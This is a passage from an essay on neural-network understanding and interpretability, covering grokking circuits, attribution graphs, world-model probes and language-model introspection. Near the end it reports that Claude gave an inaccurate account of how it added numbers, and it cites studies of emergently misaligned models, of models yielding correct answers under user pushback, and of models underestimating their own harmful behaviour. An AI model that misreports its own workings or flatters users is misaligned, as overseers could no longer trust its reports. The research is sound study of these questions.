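| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
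| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but when *p* is large the margin is very small. With *p* = 113, every frequency gives some wrong candidates a score of cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. These candidates differ from one frequency to another, so when the network adds up the scores from several frequencies, only the right answer keeps a high total.

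Nanda and colleagues found that their network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the frequencies made its predictions considerably worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent.

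The network thus explicitly represents the cosine and sine of the combined angle as directions in its activations, and it can use them because its final weights extract them linearly. Researchers could read these values only after using Fourier analysis, which describes the activations as sums of waves, and the work took a great deal of manual effort on a very small network.

### From memorising to a general method

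Before it used the circle method, the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on all the others. After thousands more epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues followed two measures through training. They removed the five frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how much the network depends on the circle method. They also kept only the five frequencies, which shows how well the circle method works on its own. Training fell into three phases:

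- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400):** the network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400):** it came to depend more and more on the circle method, which also began to work better on its own. Its answers to new pairs remained poor.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000):** it shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs shot up.

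Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The circle method can solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so weight decay favours it. A general method was therefore forming inside the network for thousands of epochs before the network's answers to new problems improved.

### Other ways to add and multiply

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the method described above the "clock" and found that some networks used another, which they called the "pizza". According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the pizza multiplies each clock score by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|. This factor is the same for every candidate answer, so at a single frequency it changes the gap between the scores but not which answer scores highest. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.90 for inputs 5 and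 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1.

Fitting the two formulas to a network's scores doesn't distinguish them well, because each explains 81 per cent of the variation in data generated from the other. A better test is to keep *a* − *b* fixed and measure how much the right answer's score still varies. On a scale where 1 means all the variation remains, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. Quine's two grammars also produced the same sentences, and nobody could examine the speakers' brains closely enough to choose between them, but researchers can examine a network that closely.

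The number of methods may depend on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that different training settings lead to different circuits, and propose that these circuits all carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method well beyond small transformers, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

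The choice of description again determined what researchers could read in networks that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier studies had found no sparse set of frequencies in these networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found one by ordering the numbers as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 5 (3⁵) by 4 (3⁴), we add the exponents and get 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³ modulo 7, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

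Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by their exponents. Four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency. None did when the numbers were in their usual order. The network had apparently turned multiplication into addition and solved it on a circle. The same regular structure appeared in about 80 per cent of networks trained from other random starting points. Nguyen's evidence doesn't include deletions like those in the addition study, so the causal case is weaker.

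### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Nobody can list in advance the variables a large language model might use, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features and then check what activates them. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz explain that calling this a Golden Gate Bridge feature requires showing that it is both *sensitive* and *specific* to the bridge. It was sensitive because it became active for many descriptions of the bridge, including "the colored bridge in SF". Since a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have responded to these descriptions, Templeton and colleagues checked that it was specific: it reached its highest strengths only for the Golden Gate Bridge and was at most weakly active for similar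 bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

Beckmann and Queloz cite the steering experiment described earlier, in which the model claimed to be the bridge, as evidence that a feature can be about something. The feature's content explains how the intervention changed the answer, which would be surprising if the feature were a mere by-product. They are responding to the sceptical objection that any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world without being about anything.

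So the model has a tokened state for the bridge, which later layers can use and investigators can read with an autoencoder. But the researchers had set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside normal operation. The experiment shows how later layers respond when the feature overwhelms everything else, and is weaker evidence about what it does in an ordinary answer.

### Tracing an answer through Texas

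To see how features work together, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew *attribution graphs*, which they presented in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to one particular answer. The researchers construct it as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few active features from a large learned set, but it learns to predict what the MLPs put out from what they take in.
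2. They run a prompt through the model and add a correction wherever the substitute's result differs from the original, so that the two agree exactly on this prompt.
3. They hold the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word, at its values for this prompt. One feature's direct contribution to a later one is then its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
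4. They draw an arrow for each contribution, discard the unimportant ones and group features with similar meanings.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have used a learned association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have identified the state as Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" and "state" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to activate features that favour the answer "Austin". A direct path also linked Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used that association as well as the two steps through Texas.

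The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for the Byzantine Empire made it answer "Constantinople", although the researchers had to add features more strongly for some places that aren't American states.

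The experiments on country features in Gemma also swapped one place for another, but there the prompt named the country. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question about Dallas nor the answer. The model computed Texas as an intermediate result, and later features used it. Texas is therefore tokened and usable, but researchers can read such results only after a lot of work, and Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

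The features come from a trained substitute, which could have created the tidy steps itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested the same kind of question without a substitute. It traced the answers through the model's ordinary neurons and found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these groups changed the answer, so the intermediate step doesn't depend on a particular way of splitting up the activations.

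### Variables in the activations, rules in the weights

In each of these networks, researchers found values that change with the input, such as whether a square is "mine", what the combined angle is, or which state is involved (Texas, for example). None of them found a statement of the rule that combines these values. The fixed weights carry out that rule, so in Cummins's terms the networks represent the variables but only execute the rules.

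The addition network shows the difference most clearly. It contains directions for the cosine and sine of the combined angle, but nothing in it represents the rule that cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Researchers could work out the scoring formula from its final weights, which are very nearly a table of cosines and sines for the 113 candidates, but no other part of the network takes that formula as an input. If a conventional program stores 113 as a separate value, a programmer can switch it to addition modulo 127 by changing that value. The network has no single place to make this change, because 113 is built into the position of every token on every circle.

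Researchers have also found parts of Othello-GPT that carry out the rule about trapping discs. When a move traps discs, one early neuron becomes active and updates the internal board to show them flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) approximated each neuron with a logical formula, like "active if this square is mine and that one is yours, or if these two are empty". Neurons for the trapping rule were concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers. The formulas are the researchers' summaries of when each neuron is active, and the network itself contains only the weights that produce this activity.

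In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of the rules in the network's activations. They examined games with three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square without trapping anything, and out of turn. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. This is the best evidence so far that the network registers violations of the rules. But the illegality of a particular move is another variable, and a network can register it without containing the rules themselves.

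Claim 1 therefore needs to specify what a system must represent explicitly to understand its subject. If representing the facts of the case at hand is enough, these networks meet the requirement in the usable sense, and arguably in the tokened sense. If the system must also represent the rules it applies to those facts, none of the results shows that these networks do so.

### Decodable and used

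Cao and colleagues' probes show that information about violations is available, but not that the network uses it. They didn't alter the activations to see whether the network's moves would change, and they leave causal claims to future work. Hu and colleagues make the distinction between available and used information one of their five principles for research on mechanisms. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. A probe's accuracy in extracting a property doesn't reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

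A high probe score may not even show that the network computed anything. Garg compared published probes with simple models that had access only to the wording of the input:

| What the probe predicts | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education or social status of a chatbot's user | 92 to 98% | 94 to 98% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on comparisons of numbers | 49% | 97% |

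In the first case, the attributes could be inferred almost completely from the text, because other models had written the conversations to reveal them. The probe's success is therefore no evidence that the chatbot represents its user, though it may. In the second case, the wording of the training sentences did not help with the new ones, so the activations must contain something more general that is related to truth. Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information.

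Interventions can show that a component matters. To find out what it does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating its supposed operation in advance and deriving what should change after an intervention and what should stay the same. The addition study comes closest to this standard, since the proposed method determines the score of every candidate for every pair of numbers. The swap from Texas to California also had a precise expected result, because California has only one capital. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a less demanding test, because many directions loosely connected with the bridge might have made the model talk about it.

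## Where do networks succeed without a single explicit rule or model?

The modular addition network used one general method for every pair of numbers, but it was tiny and had learned nothing else. Some language models instead add correctly using many narrow rules, none of which works for every sum. Researchers have found similar gaps between performance and internal organisation in networks that give directions, predict orbits and draw pictures. Each case could mean that the network doesn't understand its subject, that it understands only parts of it, or only that it failed a particular test.

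### Subtraction by partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies four language models released between 2021 and 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Its running example is 226 − 68 = 158. The models had to give the answer as their next token, so they couldn't write out any intermediate steps.

To find which parts of the model matter, the researchers patched in activations from other sums, such as 21 + 17. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads move information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

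Most of these neurons respond to a pattern people can recognise. One activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to types like these.

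Rules this crude can still produce an exact answer. Take the neuron for results between 150 and 180, and add two invented ones of the same general types, one for results between 130 and 160 and one for results that end in 8. Suppose each gives one point to every answer that fits its rule:

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
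| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, and no neuron had to calculate the exact difference. The approximate sizes of 226 and 68 are enough to place the result in the right ranges, and their last digits are enough to determine its last digit. The real model adds up the effects of many more neurons, which raise the scores by different amounts.

Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and affected other sums less. The model still got many of the matching sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer. Switching off neurons from all the types that applied to a given sum reduced accuracy much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

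These models haven't simply memorised the answers. There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and Llama 3 8B got 97 per cent of such sums right, mostly using about 3,200 neurons. But it got only 84 per cent of multiplications right, and a correct general procedure would make no errors. The model also has rules for the sums it gets wrong. Slightly more neurons applied to those sums than to the ones it got right, but together they boosted the correct answer less.

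So the models have a patchy grasp of arithmetic, at least when they answer immediately. The result may not extend to models that read numbers one digit at a time. All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits. A model that writes out its working could also follow a general procedure that no group of its neurons carries out in one step.

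### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They turned taxi rides into sequences that gave the origin, the destination and each move, such as north or south-west, and trained networks to predict the next move. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and some from random walks.

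The networks produced valid routes between new pairs of origin and destination 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

However, making legal moves can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

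A stricter test compares pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with the right map should accept the same ones after each. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the random-walk network scored 0.50, the shortest-route network 0.10 and the traffic network 0.05.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain these distortions.

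When the researchers forced detours on the shortest-route network by replacing about a tenth of its moves with the legal move it rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 6 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time, even when they replaced three quarters of its moves.

### A good map, badly used

The strange map came from the random-walk network's outputs. Vafa and colleagues had also trained a linear probe on the network's last layer that identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time, but they judged the map by the outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked further inside the same network and found a much better map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the current intersection from the activations at one layer with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A linear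 probe also usually predicted which intersection a move would lead to.

To show that the network uses its encoded position to choose moves, researchers changed that position. They chose two intersections one move away from the destination, each requiring a different move, and replaced the feature for one with the feature for the other. The network then chose the right move for its new encoded position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used the features of random intersections. The network also had a set of directions in activation space that encoded the bearing of the destination. Without them, its moves remained legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

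The network mainly had trouble tracking its position on the map. It has features for 4,516 intersections but only 1,600 dimensions, so the features overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the feature for another can become stronger, and the network may then make a move that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these confusions are harmless because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar features.

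The signal was weakest late in long rides when the destination was still far away, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The training rides started 9 moves from their destination, while the typical test ride started 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

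They also explain much of the poor score on the stricter test. In all 146 pairs of routes examined, the activations after both routes identified the right intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The continuations failed because they put the network on the kind of long journey it handled badly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test routes to require no longer planning than the training routes, to avoid mistaking poor planning for a bad map.

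The random-walk network's street map was incoherent mostly because the network sometimes lost its place. The two networks trained on shortest routes are better examples of success without a complete model. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for only 13 per cent of intersections in one network and 17 per cent in the other. With a working compass and a poor map, both networks usually found excellent routes until a detour took them somewhere unfamiliar.

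### How the inductive bias probe works

A network may have a good model of its subject and still not use it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways rather than others. The probe trains the network further on small, artificial tasks and examines how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe examines the network's activations.

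One of their examples is a counter that moves along a line of five positions. The network sees sequences of moves, R for right and L for left, that start at position 1. Both R and RRL end at position 2, so a network that tracks the position should treat them alike. The test goes as follows:

1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They label a small set of sequences according to the position where each one ends.
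3. They train a copy of the network on this set and record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions.

If *m*(*x*) is the label that the network predicts for sequence *x*, there are two scores:

R-IB = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *x* and *x*′ end in the same state )

D-IB = P( *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′), given that *x* and *x*′ end in different states )

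Here P is the proportion of cases across all the artificial tasks and pairs of sequences. A state is what the network ought to track, such as the position in this example or the board in Othello. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Both are necessary, because a network that predicted 1 for everything would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even an ideal learner would have a D-IB of ½. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

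A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, although its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. A transformer that learned the artificial tasks from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained network tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

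Linear probes can extract the board from such networks, so the information is usable in principle. The artificial tasks show that the networks don't always rely on it when they learn from 100 examples. But training on Othello helped with some new tasks. After further training to judge whether black or white had more discs, the Othello transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch. That is hard to explain if the Othello training had taught it nothing general about the board.

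### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict how the planets would move from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton explained their motion with a law that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to see whether it would progress from predictions like Kepler's to a law like Newton's. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly.

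They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the transformer's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple learner that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities gave predictions from which the program recovered the correct law every time.

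A planet's orbit reveals very little about the planet's mass when its sun is far heavier, so the transformer could hardly have worked out every quantity in Newton's formula from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to learn. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but it didn't recover the law either.

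The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, as Kepler's success suggests. It is weaker evidence that the network understands nothing about orbits, because the network handled solar systems it had never seen and so must have learned some general regularities. But it didn't learn Newton's law, which physicists consider fundamental, or at least didn't apply it to forces.

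In 2025 the researchers also gave a smaller test to three large models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as apply the law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

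### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also behave identically but be organised very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends to produce a bad kind of organisation they call a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other. For example, a network might count apples and bricks by separate methods, and the kind of object might interfere with the counting.

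Suppose two networks both compute the distance of *x* from zero. One computes *w*|*x*|, with *w* = 1. The other handles each side of zero separately, computing *u* max(0, *x*) + *v* max(0, −*x*), with *u* = *v* = 1. They give the same answer for every *x*, but doubling *w* changes the output equally on both sides, while doubling *u* changes it only for positive *x*. In Davies's terms, only the network with *w* has a common cause for its outputs on the two sides.

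The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. Users picked the pictures they liked, the program randomly changed the networks behind them, and users picked again from the results. One lineage produced a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train a network with the same architecture and new random weights to reproduce the picture. The resulting skull looks the same as the original.

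Because the only inputs are points in the picture, each unit's activity over all inputs can be viewed as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units correspond to recognisable parts, such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patterns, with almost no symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

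Kumar and colleagues conclude that the trained network doesn't understand that the skull is symmetrical. Whether they are right depends on what understanding is for. The trained network already gives the right colour for every point, so it has no new cases to get wrong, but it seems to lack a good starting point for learning to draw other skulls. The comparison also favours the bred network. Breeding changes weights and keeps the pictures that people like, so it should favour networks in which a changed weight still gives a sensible picture, whereas training by gradient descent didn't reward this.

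The hypothesis is harder to test in large models. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that the newer model might still use separate methods that now all give the right answer, as in the skull. That is possible, but it means better answers can't count against the hypothesis, so researchers would have to look inside the model to test it. The paper also cites the finding that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using an approximate rule that something near 40 plus something near 50 is about 92.

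Gradient descent doesn't have to produce fractured representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for making them easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. When networks were trained this way to draw Picbreeder images, their hidden units were visibly more orderly. In another experiment, transformers learning to divide modulo 97 typically reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems about 12 times sooner with the second network than with weight decay alone. So regular representations may help a network to generalise, though this experiment, too, used small networks.

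### Does it matter if the rules are partial?

Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models use many shallow rules, but deny that this rules out understanding. A model can have general and narrow mechanisms at once, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" both by way of Texas and through a direct association with Dallas. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism produces a particular answer, instead of whether models in general understand. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly calls such understanding real but fractured.

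On this view, finding a narrow rule doesn't show that there is no general one. But the view needs evidence of a general mechanism for the task. In Llama 3, narrow rules accounted for most of the model's success at arithmetic, so a general method could explain little of it. The random-walk network had a general mechanism, although the map implied by its routes suggested it didn't.

People also rely on partial rules. The professional chick sexers spoke of memorising types, and many people check a sum by its rough size and last digit. A single explicit rule can even hurt performance. The six-year-olds who believed that everything balances in the middle did worse than younger children who went by feel. If understanding required more than partial rules, many human experts wouldn't understand their work.

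However, someone who estimates a sum can usually fall back on a written method if the estimate looks wrong. Kumar and colleagues speculate that people may also hold several representations of one idea for a while, but do so deliberately and eventually settle on one. If they are right, people differ from these networks less in having partial rules than in being able to notice when the rules conflict and replace them with something better.

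It is also unclear how far these results apply to current models. The taxi, orbit and skull networks each learned a single task from a narrow kind of data. Later work with the taxi routes, such as *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), also trains networks specifically for the experiments. The kind of data matters, since networks trained on random walks had far better maps than those trained on shortest routes. A large part of the internet includes the same facts in many more contexts, which might lead a model trained on it to form general mechanisms.

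Making a model larger may not be enough for it to learn a single general rule for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same collection of narrow rules in Llama 3 70B as in Llama 3 8B. However, both models date from 2024, and the finding covers only arithmetic problems that they answered without writing out intermediate steps.

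## Can language models state what they know and how they work?

A network trained on Othello can output only moves, but a language model can make statements. Some are about the subject matter, such as "6 + 9 = 15", and others are about the model's own processing, such as "I carried the 1". A model can give the correct sum and still misdescribe how it got there. We therefore have to specify what a model can report before we call its knowledge explicit in the reportable sense.

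### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also used their attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer. In this path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path determined the last digit. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

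Neither path is enough alone, because the estimate can't distinguish 92 from 95, and the last digit allows 5, 15, 25 and so on. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be quite rough, since any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

Children learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 tens. Without the carried 1 they would get 85. Claude's method needs no carrying because its estimate rules out 85.

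The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it had got there, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1. They traced the "95" in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Claude's explanation is correct arithmetic and mentions 6 + 9, which the model did use. But the model did not carry a 1, as a person would have.

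Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add by having its weights adjusted until it got sums right. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the method.

The features affect the model's output, at least in some settings. The one for 6 + 9 also became active when the model had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year was 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

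The mismatch concerns one sum in a 2024 model, but other models also add without carrying. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and proposed that the models place numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the clock method described earlier.

When a model writes out its working, however, the digits it writes become part of its input. If it writes down a carried 1 and this affects the next digit, it really has carried the 1.

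### Reasons people give for their choices

The participants in Arthur Reber's grammar experiments could say little about the rules behind their answers. Claude's account was fluent but wrong, and psychologists have found that people give such accounts too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

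Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit of a stocking, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If they are right, an outsider should be able to give the same explanation.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read the file of an applicant for a crisis counsellor job, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants rated her and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, estimated how such details would affect their own judgments.

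The researchers worked out the true effects by comparing participants whose files did and didn't include each detail. For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' estimates correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders were about as inaccurate. So even an accurate report is no evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given it. Nisbett and Wilson suggested calling people aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer could.

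They acknowledged that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They did not claim that people could never report such processes accurately. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

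Claude's explanation, like the shoppers', sounds like introspection but could come from general knowledge. Anyone asked how people add 36 and 59 would describe carrying, without knowing anything about Claude. The shoppers relied on a theory about people, which will often be true of them because they are people. Claude's account also comes from people, but Claude adds differently. The evidence also differs. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only by comparing many choices, so they couldn't say which shoppers it had influenced, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of a single answer.

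### Do models know their own habits?

Some models can describe habits that nobody has told them they have. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a habit, such as making risky decisions, but didn't describe it. The models could describe the habit when asked. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) count this result among the growing evidence that models can introspect, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

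Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's descriptions of itself change along with its behaviour. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model harmful in general, then on data that reverses this. The harmful versions rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original model and the corrected versions rated themselves, although the prompts contained no examples of their behaviour.

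The self-ratings are informative, but they may not come from self-examination. A model that has learned to give alarming answers might call itself harmful because that is another alarming answer. The self-rating would then disappear when the model stopped giving such answers, as Vaugrante and colleagues observed.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outsider is a stricter test. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same data. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could do this by simulating its own response. Similarly, people can find out which hand they would use to open a door by imagining opening it, without knowing why they would use that hand.

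Without special training, models do much worse. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 versions of models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine kinds of behaviour. One was how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, which they measured separately for each academic subject. They then compared the measured rates with predictions from several sources:

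| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
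| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own did. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the models showed no awareness of their own tendencies. The newest models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

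Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general.

The models may have differed too little on some of these tests for self-knowledge to matter. Almost all of them did worse on the same academic subjects, so a model could predict its own results from how models do in general. Their behaviour differed much more when they worked as agents under a set of policies, but in those tests they saw only the start of a long interaction, and the rest would be hard to predict even with good self-knowledge.

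### Noticing an inserted concept

Another approach is to change something inside a model and see whether its report changes to match. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a direction, *v*, that stands for bread.
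2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
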